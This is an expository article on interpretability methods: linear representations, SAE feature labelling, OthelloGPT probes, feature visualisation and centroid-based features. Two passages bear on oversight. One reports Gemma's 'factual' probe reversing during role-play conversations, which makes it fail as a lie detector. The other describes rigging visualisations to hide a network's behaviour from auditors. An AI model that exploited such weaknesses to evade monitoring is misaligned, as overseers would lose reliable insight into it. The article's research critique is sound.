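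These experiments suggest that steering more closely matches a change in the input when it follows a path that natural activations take. But the path bends, so the right direction depends on the starting point, as in the two-unit example. Wurgaft and colleagues also knew in advance which concept to look for and how its values were ordered. Even a close match with natural activations may not identify a single direction. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares steering methods with the effect of a prompt and reports that methods steering all layers can closely match the prompt's activations in a given layer while using quite different vectors there.

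### Following a direction from layer to layer

If tracing a direction straight back to the input is too difficult, a researcher might trace it back one layer at a time. A direction in layer 20 could have a counterpart in layer 19, which could have one in layer 18, and so on until the features are simple enough to relate to words.

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, tested whether such counterparts exist in Gemma 2, using the directions of an SAE trained on each layer. Their method pairs every direction $d_i^A$ in one layer with exactly one direction $d_{\pi(i)}^B$ in another, so as to minimise the total squared distance

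$$\sum_i \big\lVert d_i^A - d_{\pi(i)}^B \big\rVert_2^2.$$

The matching used all of the SAEs' weights, but using only the directions worked about as well. Each direction was first multiplied by the threshold above which its feature becomes active, because activations grow from layer to layer. A language model then compared written descriptions of the paired features.

Balagansky and colleagues matched features between layers. Almost no matched pairs had the same meaning in the first layers, but the share increased after layer 10. When they matched features from layers 10, 12 and 20 with those of later layers, the similarity gradually declined but remained substantial for about five layers. From layer 10 onwards, they could also skip a layer and estimate its output from the matched features with little loss in prediction quality.

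A chain of matches would therefore probably break before it reached the input. The SAEs may cause part of the problem, since those for the early layers differ widely in how many features are active at once, and the estimates improved when the SAEs were more alike in this respect. But exact pairing also fails in principle if a layer combines "red" and "square" into "red square", because the new feature has two sources and no single counterpart. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features do not match one to one.

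Even a successful match may show only that a feature has persisted, not how the model computed it, because a direction that one layer writes to the residual stream can remain there for several layers. The layers where a feature first forms are the most informative for translating it into a statement about inputs, but a simple match is least likely there.

### Should a deep feature have an input pattern?

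Defenders of the LRH can reply that a direction shouldn't be expected to have a single counterpart among inputs. A useful cat feature in a late layer should respond to cats of any colour, in any position and from any angle. No pattern of pixels is common to all these pictures, so the feature's gradient with respect to the input has to differ between them. Black and colleagues describe bringing such distant inputs together as part of what a network does, and call it representational convergence.

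If the gradient of $v^\top h(x)$ were the same for every input, $v^\top h(x)$ would be an affine function of the input, and a network would need only one layer to compute it. A direction with a single counterpart among inputs would therefore represent only simple features, such as the brightness of a region. Elhage and colleagues never limited the LRH to such features, so a gradient that varies between inputs is not evidence against it.

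A feature can have a simple description even when its gradients at different inputs point in opposite directions. Suppose a network has one input $x$ and two units, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The reading along (1, 1) is $h_1 + h_2 = |x|$, the distance from zero. Its gradient is 1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones, so it averages to zero over equal numbers of each.

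The defence succeeds against the demand for a fixed input pattern, but the direction still doesn't identify the feature. In the same layer, the reading along (1, −1) is $x$ itself, and one can't tell from the two vectors alone which reading measures only size and which also keeps the sign. That requires knowing the weights of the earlier layer or trying different inputs, including negative ones, because the two readings are equal for all positive inputs.

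## Why examples and pictures do not settle what a direction means

Researchers usually name a direction by looking at the inputs that score high on it. They run a large dataset through the network, compute the reading $v^\top h(x)$ for every input, and look for something the ten or twenty highest-scoring inputs have in common. If these are all questions about songs, they label the direction "songs".

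This method doesn't require knowing the earlier layers' weights, but the label can be no better than the dataset. In the small network, the readings along (1, 1) and (1, −1) are $|x|$ and $x$. A researcher who had only the inputs 1, 2, 5 and 9 would label both directions "large numbers".

### Labels written by a language model

An SAE can have tens of thousands of directions, too many for people to label by hand. In 2023, Bills and colleagues automated the work by having GPT-4 describe the units of GPT-2. The procedure, as Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, set it out, has three steps:

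1. A language model, the explainer, receives some of the highest-scoring inputs with the reading at each word, rounded to a scale from 0 to 10. It writes a short description of what the direction responds to.
2. A second model, the simulator, receives the description and some other inputs without their readings. It predicts the reading at each word.
3. The score of the description is the correlation between the predicted and the true readings.

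For example, if the true readings for four words are 0, 0, 9 and 1 and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0, the correlation is 0.99. A high score means the description predicts the readings on text like that used in the test. It doesn't show that training produced the feature, since directions in random networks can also get high interpretability scores. And if the test inputs come from the same dataset as the examples, the test can't reveal what the dataset leaves out. For instance, a simulator given the description "large numbers" will do very well on a test that uses only 1, 2, 5 and 9.

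### The label depends on the dataset

The same thing happens with real text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, drawn from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and online novels. They represented each sentence by BERT's last-layer activation at a special token that stands for the whole sentence, and looked at the ten highest-scoring sentences for individual units.

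For unit 221, the top Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences in one of the Wikipedia sets described historical events and began with a date, while those in the novels described someone taking an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Anyone who had used only one collection would have had a clear label and no reason to doubt it.

To find out how common this is, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-scoring or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single units, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. The average unit had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

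The result for random directions is the bigger problem for naming directions. If a random direction looks as meaningful as an individual unit does, a clear pattern among a direction's top examples is no evidence that the direction has any special role in the network.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection occupies its own region of the activation space, so a linear classifier can tell the collections apart. The sentences furthest along a direction within one region are often neighbours, so they tend to share a topic whatever the direction is. A few unusual sentences also recur. The 1% of Quora questions that lay furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places, although the illusion persisted when the researchers left them out.

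Some directions in BERT do keep a meaning across different kinds of text. The researchers also sorted each collection into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, it did for 23–30% of all pairs of a unit and a word, compared with 1.7% by chance. It did in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, far more than chance would produce if the collections were independent. The directions that keep a meaning are still a small minority of those that seem meaningful in one kind of text, and looking at the top ten sentences is a poor way to find them.

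### The label depends on the concepts people try

A researcher using a probe chooses a concept first and then looks for a direction that matches it. A failed probe may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong concept, as the best-known apparent counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis shows.

OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip the opponent's discs by enclosing them. The model receives only the list of moves so far, not the state of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that a nonlinear probe could recover the board state from the model's activations, while linear probes did poorly. This suggested that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

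Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's discs. The table gives the share of squares that each probe classified correctly.

| Probe | Before the first layer (%) | Best result at any depth (%) |
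|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2 | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9 | 99.6 |

Guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game already gives 61.8% accuracy, so the linear probe for black and white learned little. The probe for "mine" and "yours" was almost perfect on the same activations. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly identical accuracies for these labels and finds that a linear probe succeeds in a single-layer version of the model.

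The exclusive-or example explains how a linear probe can fail on the labels "black" and "white" but succeed on "mine" and "yours". Let $m$ be +1 for a "mine" disc and −1 for a "yours" disc, and let $t$ be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when $m \cdot t = 1$. If a layer stores $m$ and $t$ along separate directions, no linear probe can read their product, but a nonlinear probe can compute it.

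Nanda and colleagues also showed that the model uses the directions they found. When they shifted the activations to switch a disc from "yours" to "mine", the model's predicted moves contained an average of 0.10 errors under the rules for the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the shift and 0.12 with the earlier nonlinear editing method. Some of the model's attention heads attended only to the player's own moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the new labels better than the old ones.

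The success raises a problem for the hypothesis as a whole. OthelloGPT began as evidence against linear representation and became evidence for it because someone thought of a better description of the board. Lee and colleagues' complaint that the weak form of the LRH is hard to refute applies here too. If researchers may redefine a feature after seeing the result, the weak form even becomes true automatically. For any direction $v$ in any network, one can define the feature

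$$f(x) = v^\top h(x),$$

and a linear readout recovers this feature with no error at all. An untrained network represents countless features of this kind.

The change from colours to players is not empty in this way, because the rules of the game define "mine" and "yours" without reference to the network. Nanda and colleagues also tested the probes on 1,000 games that were not used to train them. Even so, they admit that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. Suppose a network that models gravity has a unit whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

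Naming a direction from its top examples is closer to the empty case, because the researcher sees what the direction responds to before deciding which feature it represents. Lee and colleagues use a definition that fixes the feature in advance. Under that definition, the claim that OthelloGPT linearly represents black and white fails at any strict tolerance, but the claim that it linearly represents "mine" and "yours" succeeds, and the two results are compatible. Lee and colleagues also warn that one name can cover different features. In the work of Park and colleagues, "gender" is the difference between words such as "king" and "queen", while the gender-bias feature in Claude 3 Sonnet concerns sentences such as one about asking a nurse a question.

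### A label can fail later in the same conversation

A direction's label may be accurate at the start of a conversation and wrong a few messages later. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked directions for "factual" through conversations with Gemma 3, mainly the 27-billion-parameter version. They wrote general yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and trained a linear probe on the activations at "Yes" or "No" to tell true answers from false ones.

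In a preliminary experiment, a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the transcript continued with two questions and absurd answers. False answers to new questions then scored higher than true ones along the "factual" direction. The probe may have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues trained a second probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts so that it had to separate true from false answers in both.

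They then inserted longer conversations before the questions. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers measured how well the probe still worked by the margin

$$\sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, and $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the true and false answers to question $q_i$. If a true answer scores 2 and the false one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores become −1 and 1, it subtracts 2.

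The margin stayed roughly the same throughout for general questions, but for questions on the topic of the conversation it changed from positive to negative, so the probe now ranked the false answers as more factual overall. The model's own answers also became less accurate. Its accuracy fell from 86.4% to 36.4% on questions about its consciousness, where the researchers counted denials of experience as correct, and from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general factual questions.

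The shift appeared in every layer from the point where the probe first worked reliably. It was much the same whether Gemma had written its side of the conversation or the researchers had inserted a script from another model. The 12-billion-parameter version showed a somewhat weaker shift, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also reversed on opposite day, but it did no better than chance on the questions about consciousness even without a conversation, so the researchers could not use it for the main test.

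Either the direction's meaning changed during the conversation, or it meant something other than "factual" all along, such as "what the character now speaking would treat as true". Two further results favour the second possibility. When the script was an argument between two AIs, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. When the model told a science-fiction story at the user's request, the readings changed much less. Lampinen and colleagues also interpret the shifts as role play rather than changes in the model's beliefs.

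The second description keeps the meaning constant by redefining the feature after the fact, but researchers can test its predictions on new conversations. The difference between the descriptions hardly matters to someone who wants to use the probe as a lie detector, because the probe gives the wrong answer either way.

The effect of steering can also reverse depending on the earlier conversation. In a separate experiment, steering along one direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation, but less likely after the chakra conversation. With the questions about consciousness, steering had a similar effect before and after, so a successful test in one long conversation doesn't guarantee success in another. The study covers only a few conversations, chosen to be extreme. Its main readings come from a point after the answer,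 so they cannot show whether the model uses the "factual" direction to decide what to say.

### Pictures that maximise a unit

With image networks, researchers can construct an input instead of searching a dataset for one. Feature visualisation starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase a unit's activation, or the reading along a direction, until a recognisable pattern appears. But the resulting picture may have little to do with how the network handles photographs.

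Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which the two have nothing to do with each other. Suppose unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. The researchers trained a small classifier $E$ to give 1 for natural images and 0 for the artificial patterns that arise during visualisation, and wired up a new unit $A$ that amounts to

$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big), \qquad A = B + C,$$

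with a very large constant $k$. For a photograph, $E = 1$, so $B$ is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During visualisation, $E = 0$, so $C$ is zero and $A$ equals $D$. The unit detects feathers in every photograph, but its visualisation is a doughnut.

In this way they could give every output unit of InceptionV1 the picture that belonged to a different class, or a picture of the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they made all 512 units in one layer of another network produce almost the same picture, with no change in accuracy. A company could in principle use such methods to hide from an auditor what its network does.

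Nobody expects ordinary training to produce a circuit like this, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined the original InceptionV1. If the visualisation for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the layers before the output as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations' scores stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only after that. The network therefore processes the visualisation for "cat" differently from photographs of cats, though both activate the cat unit. The test covered only visualisations of output units, and it doesn't show that such pictures misrepresent what a unit detects.

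Geirhos and colleagues also prove that no improvement of the method can make it reliable for an arbitrary network. Visualisation finds at best the inputs where a function is highest and lowest, and these say little about the rest. Take two functions of a number $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(100x - 99), \qquad g(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 100x).$$

Both $f$ and $g$ have their lowest value, 0, at $x = 0$ and their highest value, 1, at $x = 1$. But at $x = 0.5$, $f$ is 0 and $g$ is 1. Someone who knows only the extremes can do no better than guess 0.5 at that point, which could be wrong by half the range. The theorem extends this result to piecewise-linear functions in general and to neural networks. It covers the worst case, not how most trained units behave, but the same argument applies to labels based only on the highest-scoring examples from a dataset.

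### Concept vectors across layers and locations

The TCAV method derives its concept vectors from examples that people have chosen. A vector's meaning depends on the layer and on those examples, even though it seems settled in advance.

*Explaining Explainability* asks when vectors from two layers can stand for the same thing. Let $F$ be the map from the activations of one layer to those of a later one. A push along $v_1$ in the first layer is equivalent to a push along $v_2$ in the second if

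$$F(h + v_1) = F(h) + v_2$$

for every activation $h$. For a smooth $F$, this holds only if $F$ is an affine map plus a part that repeats itself exactly each time $h$ moves by $v_1$. A trained network is very unlikely to have this form, for much the same reason that a direction has no fixed counterpart among inputs.

TCAV can therefore give conflicting results at different layers of the same network. In a network trained on artificial pictures of coloured shapes, a cross seemed to count in favour of the class "solid red squares" at one layer and against it at the next, although a linear classifier could detect shapes at both with over 93% accuracy. In a network trained on ImageNet, stripes seemed to favour "tiger" in one late layer and to be irrelevant in earlier ones. Such conflicts were in the minority. The direction of the influence differed between at least a quarter of the layers and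 the rest for 23% of the concept-class combinations in the artificial pictures, and for 14% in ImageNet.

A concept vector can also pick up other features that its example pictures share. If stripes always appear on the left of the example pictures, the vector represents stripes on the left. In another test, only triangles could be red in the training pictures, and the vector for "red" appeared to favour the class "striped triangles". The network had classified all 2,374 pictures with striped triangles correctly, so it probably wasn't relying on red. The choice of comparison pictures, which lack the concept, matters too. For signs of skin cancer, concept vectors were right only 50–65% of the time when the comparison pictures were random, and 60–75% of the time when doctors had confirmed that the sign was absent.

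*Explaining Explainability* recommends testing several layers, checking whether related concepts have similar vectors, and plotting which parts of the picture a vector depends on. These checks can expose a misleading vector but don't correct it. A vector's dependence on location can even be useful, because comparing vectors for stripes on the left and stripes on the right shows whether the network treats them differently.

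### Testing labels for image SAEs

SAEs find directions without chosen examples, but someone must still name them. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the explainer and simulator to images. They split each image into a grid of 16 patches and had one model describe every patch in words. A language model then wrote a label from five high-scoring images and used it to predict the readings for five other high-scoring images and five random ones.

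Across 27 combinations of SAE, image network and dataset, the SAEs reconstructed the activations well, accounting for 89–99% of the variance, but the average correlation between predicted and true readings ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. Good reconstruction therefore did not indicate that the directions had labels that worked on other images.

A low score may result from the patch descriptions, which lose visual detail, or from the language model. Two checks suggest that the scores are informative. Shuffling the descriptions reduced the score from 0.35 to about zero in one setting. In a small survey with two directions, the model's scores for individual images correlated at 0.62 with those of human participants, though with only 14 images, the true correlation could be anywhere between 0.13 and 0.87.

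Chiaburu and colleagues also compared the scores with other common measures of SAE quality and found no strong correlation with any of them. Sparser SAEs had directions that were farther from perpendicular, whereas the LRH, as they state it, suggests that sparse strengths and nearly perpendicular directions should occur together. But SAEs of the same type had almost the same sparsity, so this correlation mainly reflects differences between three types of SAE. Chiaburu and colleagues present the results as a challenge to the LRH because their version requires directions to match concepts that people understand. Elhage and colleagues' preferred definition of a feature doesn't require this, so it could still count a direction without a good label as a feature.

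### Describing what a direction does to the output

One remedy is to describe a direction by its effects as well as its causes. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, proposed two ways to do this for language models. The first, which takes less compute, compares the direction with the model's word vectors, as Arad and colleagues did, and lists the words that the direction most promotes or suppresses. The second amplifies the direction while the model reads 32 short texts, then records which words become more likely. A language model then turns either list into a description.

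The inputs that activate a direction can be quite different from the outputs it promotes. One feature was active mainly in text about business and competition, but amplifying it promoted words related to war. Both descriptions are accurate, and together they suggest a feature for expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two tests to compare the descriptions on thousands of SAE directions and single units from four models. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description, and five that should not. The description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For the output test, another model read the description and three sets of text, each written while a different feature was amplified. It had to pick the set that matched the description, with a one-in-three chance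 of guessing correctly.

Descriptions based on top examples did better on the input test, and descriptions based on the output did better on the output test, by as much as 15 to 30 percentage points. For single units in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, descriptions based on top examples passed the input test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% and 74.0% for the two output-based methods. Combining all the information worked best overall, and in Gemma 2 the combined descriptions beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests.

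This remedy addresses the first criticism better than the second, because it checks whether a label describes something the output depends on. But even the best descriptions passed the output test only about 66% of the time for SAE directions in the residual stream, and 45–50% of the time for directions in MLP layers. The method can describe only what the vocabulary can express, so it may fail for a feature such as a word's position in the text. It also works less well in early layers, where a direction affects the output mostly through what later layers do with it.

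### Testing labels on new inputs

The other remedy is to test a label on inputs that weren't used to choose it. Such a test can help to choose between several labels, though it doesn't improve any of them. Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, had a model write several descriptions of each unit and kept the one that best predicted the unit's activations. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' comparison, this raised the pass rate on the input test for Llama's units from 85.6% to 89.8%. The output-based descriptions still did better on the output test.

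New inputs can also reveal responses that a dataset missed. Some SAE features seem dead because nothing in the dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features from Gemma 2 and wrote prompts based on the words that each feature promotes or suppresses. In the residual stream, 62% of the features responded to at least one prompt, compared with 9% in MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts were just a start marker and a single word, so this doesn't show that the features matter in ordinary text.

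A stricter test uses counterfactual inputs, which differ in only one property. To check whether BERT's unit 221 responds to songs, one could take a question about the meaning of a song and replace the song with a novel. If the activation hardly changes, the label is wrong, even though all the top examples mention songs. Lampinen and colleagues partly did this by having a model rewrite each question so that the opposite answer became true, which kept the probe from relying on the topic or on the word "yes".

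Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test is less strict, because its two groups of sentences can differ in many ways. It would probably not have caught the BERT illusion. Sentences about songs may well activate unit 221 more than neutral ones do, so the labels "songs" and "historical dates" could both pass. The test checks whether inputs that fit the label activate the feature, but not whether other inputs activate it just as strongly. To find those, researchers have to search varied text for high activations that the label doesn't predict, and no finite search can rule out that some remain.

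## Replacing activations with centroids

Researchers who use interventions or better labels still look for directions among activations, and then check separately what each direction does and which inputs activate it. Walker and colleagues instead propose the linear centroids hypothesis (LCH), which identifies features with linear directions among centroids, vectors that summarise how a part of the network maps its inputs to its outputs. They argue that this answers both criticisms, because a centroid depends on how the part's output changes with its input and lies in the same space as that input.

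### From linear regions to centroids

Let $f(x) = Ax + b$ be the affine map that a part of a ReLU network applies in the linear region containing $x$. The matrix $A$ is then the part's Jacobian $J(x)$, and the centroid is the sum of its rows:

$$\mu_x = J(x)^\top \mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *GrokAlign*, proved that this formula gives the centroids of piecewise-affine networks. One can also compute it for smooth networks such as transformers, although its geometric interpretation then holds only approximately. Software can calculate $\mu_x$ in one backward pass, without working out the whole Jacobian.

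The name comes from power diagrams, a way of dividing a space into regions. Each region $k$ has a centroid $\mu_k$ and a number $r_k$, called its radius, and a point $x$ belongs to the region for which

$$\lVert x - \mu_k \rVert^2 - r_k$$

is smallest. If all the radii are equal, each point simply belongs to the nearest centroid. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019), in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, proved that the linear regions of a ReLU layer form a power diagram. The centroid of a region is the sum of the rows of its matrix $A$, and the radius is $\lVert \mu_k \rVert^2 + 2\,\mathbf{1}^\top b$.

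The two-unit layer $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ gives a small example. The last column applies the rule to the input (2, 1):

| Active units | Centroid | Radius | $\lVert x - \mu_k \rVert^2 - r_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | (2, 0) | 4 | −3 |
| first | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| second | (1, −1) | 2 | 3 |
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 5 |

The first row has the smallest value, and both units are indeed active for this input. The rule works because, with these radii, the expression equals $\lVert x \rVert^2$ minus twice the sum of the outputs that region $k$'s affine map would give. Each ReLU unit outputs the larger of zero and its weighted sum, so the correct region is the one with the largest total output, which is why the formula weights the outputs equally.

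The four centroids are also the gradients of the reading along (1, 1) in the same layer. A centroid is therefore the input counterpart of the direction that weights all outputs equally. This counterpart changes from region to region, which was the difficulty behind the second criticism. Under the LCH, these changes are the data, and researchers look for linear structure in them.

Centroids have two advantages over activations. First, if a part's output doesn't depend on one of its inputs, the corresponding column of the Jacobian is zero, so the centroid has a zero there too. Second, the centroid stays the same when the part's internals change but its function doesn't. For example, inserting a matrix $Q$ and multiplying by its inverse in the next layer doesn't change the Jacobian.

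### Why features might form lines

Walker and colleagues formalise a feature as a group of regions whose boundaries are nearly parallel. In a power diagram, the boundary between two neighbouring regions is perpendicular to the difference between their centroids. If the boundaries are exactly parallel, these differences are parallel too, so the centroids lie on a line. If the boundaries are only nearly parallel, with a cosine of at least $1 - \varepsilon$ between any two of their normals, each step from one centroid to the next departs from the line by at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ of its length, which is 14% for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

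In the two-unit layer, the second unit is active when $x_1$ is greater than $x_2$. Activating it adds (1, −1) to the centroid, whether or not the first unit is active. The property "$x_1$ is greater than $x_2$" therefore has its own direction among the centroids, in the subspace sense of the LRH.

Walker and colleagues saw similar lines in a small network trained to decide whether a point in the plane is inside a star. The boundaries of the network's linear regions ran roughly parallel to the star's edges, and the centroids lined up accordingly. Before training, the centroids were arranged much like the input points, and the lines emerged gradually as the network learned.

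The theory is weaker for deep networks. In the paper's April 2026 version, Theorem 3.4 was an equivalence between features and centroids that lie close to lines or other flat subspaces. In the revised version, the corresponding theorem is only that features produce such centroids. The converse needs care because, in the two-unit layer, the centroids (1, 1) and (1, −1) lie on a vertical line, as any two points lie on some line, but neither of the layer's boundaries is perpendicular to it.

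Even in the remaining direction, a feature of a deep layer can produce many lines. Mapping the centroids back to the network's input multiplies them by the transposed Jacobian of the earlier layers, which differs between those layers' linear regions. The theorem therefore guarantees only one approximate line for each region. Balestriero and colleagues found that in standard image networks no two images from a dataset ever shared a linear region. If this also holds for the earlier layers alone, each guaranteed line contains the centroid of at most one image, which makes the guarantee trivial because any single point lies on a line. Neighbouring regions may have similar Jacobians, which would make their lines nearly coincide, but this would have to be measured.

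### Experiments with centroids

The most direct test of the first criticism used the coloured FashionMNIST pictures, where a probe could read the colour from the activations even when the colour was random. When Walker and colleagues trained the probe on centroids instead, its accuracy fell as colour became less relevant to the class, as the hypothesis predicts. This is good evidence that centroids reflect what the network uses better than activations do in this setting. However, the experiment doesn't test whether centroids keep every property that the network uses.

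One experiment compared dictionaries learned by TopK SAEs trained on centroids and on activations from the last MLP block of DINOv2, a vision transformer, using Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. A classifier given only which dictionary features were active recognised new images more accurately with the centroid dictionary. More of that dictionary's features were also active on new images. In one example, each dictionary was used to find the eight images whose active features best matched those of a golf ball image. The centroid dictionary's matches all showed white balls with black text, while the activation dictionary's matches included some orange balls.

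Walker and colleagues also compared the DINOv2 dictionaries with ones from DINOv3, a later model that they expected to refine the same features. They matched each DINOv2 direction to the most similar DINOv3 direction. The cosines were high for centroids, but for activations a large share were only around 0.4, which they take as a sign of spurious features. This comparison is hard to interpret because cosines depend on the coordinates, and separately trained models need not share them. The centroids could also be similar for a trivial reason. If the part includes the skip connection, so that it computes $x + f(x)$, its centroid is $\mathbf{1} + J_f^\top\mathbf{1}$, and every model's centroids share the component $\mathbf{1}$.

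In a language model, Walker and colleagues tested whether centroids can locate an important unit. Clement and Joseph had found a neuron in layer 31 of GPT2-Large, number 892, that is responsible for predicting the word "an". They found it by patching every neuron in the layer. Walker and colleagues instead measured how much altering each neuron changes the centroids near an input:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal N|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal N} \frac{\lVert \mu_x - \mu_x^{(i)} \rVert_2}{\lVert \mu_x \rVert_2},$$

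where $\mu_x^{(i)}$ is the centroid after the change to neuron $i$, and $\mathcal N$ contains 256 random points close to the original activation. The prompt described picking a pear from a pear tree and then picking something from an apple tree. Neuron 892 scored at about the 99.8th percentile, so only about ten of the layer's 5,120 neurons scored as high. The ranking was stable when the neighbourhood changed in size. This would be a useful way to shorten a list of candidates, but it is one neuron whose role was already known.

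Walker and colleagues next tested how well directions in Llama 3.1 8B separate true statements from false ones. They took a dataset of non-factual texts that end in either a likely or an unlikely word, and built each direction by subtracting the average for the unlikely texts from the average for the likely ones. In layer 12, the direction built from centroids separated true from false statements in other datasets better than the one built from activations. Walker and colleagues conclude that centroids capture the act of producing a true statement rather than the concept of truth.

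That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The direction comes from texts that differ in plausibility, not truth. True statements are often more plausible than false ones, so a direction that transfers well may be detecting plausibility in both cases. Walker and colleagues also didn't test whether changing the centroid direction changes the model's answers.

Finally, they used centroids as saliency maps, pictures that highlight the parts of an image that matter to a network. If the part of the network being studied starts at the pixels, each centroid is a picture. Averaging the centroids of slightly altered copies of an image made the picture clearer. For the image classifier ConvNeXt-L, the averaged picture showed recognisable outlines of the object, and these were clearer still in a version of the network trained to resist adversarial changes to its inputs. Networks with random weights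 gave uninformative pictures. This control is useful because some other saliency methods give similar pictures for trained and untrained networks.

All of these experiments come from the group that proposed the hypothesis. As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication or a critique.

### What centroids cost

Walker and colleagues state that extracting centroids takes about 10–15% longer than extracting activations, and call the difference negligible. Their appendix gives these times:

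| Experiment | Centroids (seconds) | Activations (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO dictionaries | 8.7 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 881 | 771 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B probes | 2,329 | 470 | 5.0 |

The stated range fits the two image experiments, but the Llama experiment took five times as long with centroids. According to the appendix, this difference is larger but still minor compared with the time needed to load the model and save the activations. A fivefold increase is manageable for a few thousand statements. It would matter more for training an SAE on a large language model, which requires vectors from a very large number of tokens.

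### Used features that leave no trace

Several problems follow from the formula. Unless a source is cited, the arguments below are derived from the definition of a centroid and are not published findings.

A centroid is constant within a linear region, so it can't distinguish inputs to which the part applies the same affine map. In the shape-and-colour network, with $h = (s, c)$ and $y = h_1$, the output layer's Jacobian is (1, 0), so its centroid is (1, 0) for every picture. The centroid correctly omits the unused colour, but it also omits the shape, which is all the output depends on. A probe trained on these centroids can only guess whether a picture shows a square or a circle.

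The centroid (1, 0) is the shape direction, so it does show what the layer responds to. This is because the layer has one output, which makes its centroid the same as its weight vector. A linear layer with many outputs still has only one centroid, which can't show what that layer responds to. For example, the last step of a language model is a linear operation that takes the inner product of the activation $\lambda(x)$ with each stored word vector. The centroid of this operation is the sum of all the word vectors, whatever the text, so it would not reveal the gender direction of Park and colleagues, for which the theory of linear representation is strongest.

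Starting the part earlier, so that it includes nonlinear layers, often solves this problem. But even a nonlinear part can lose a feature. Consider a network that turns a number into a yes-or-no answer with a steep ramp:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1).$$

The output is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for inputs above 1. The slope is zero in both regions, so both have the centroid 0. The inputs −1 and 2 therefore have the same centroid despite having different outputs. The two regions differ only in the offset $b$, which is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for inputs above 1. The formula for the radius includes the offset, but the formula for the centroid does not.

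Walker and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the centroids, and they recommend work that combines centroids with radii. The ramp shows that leaving out the radii can matter. When a classifier assigns nearly all probability to one answer, its output is often nearly flat around the input, and the offset may then hold most of the information.

### Adding up the outputs

The vector of ones weights every output equally. This weighting follows naturally from the geometry of a ReLU layer, but it is unrelated to how later layers or a user will combine the outputs. Features can cancel in the sum, and properties that don't affect the final answer can dominate it.

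Both happen in a classifier with two scores, or logits, one for "square" and one for "circle". Let its inputs be the shape $s$ and the colour $c$, and let the logits be

$$z_1 = s + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c), \qquad z_2 = -s + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c).$$

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Here the difference is $2s$, so colour has no effect on the probabilities. But the logits' sum is $10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c)$, so the centroid is (0, 10) for red pictures and (0, 0) for blue ones. A linear probe on the centroids can recover the colour perfectly but not the shape at all, so the first criticism applies to centroids as well as activations.

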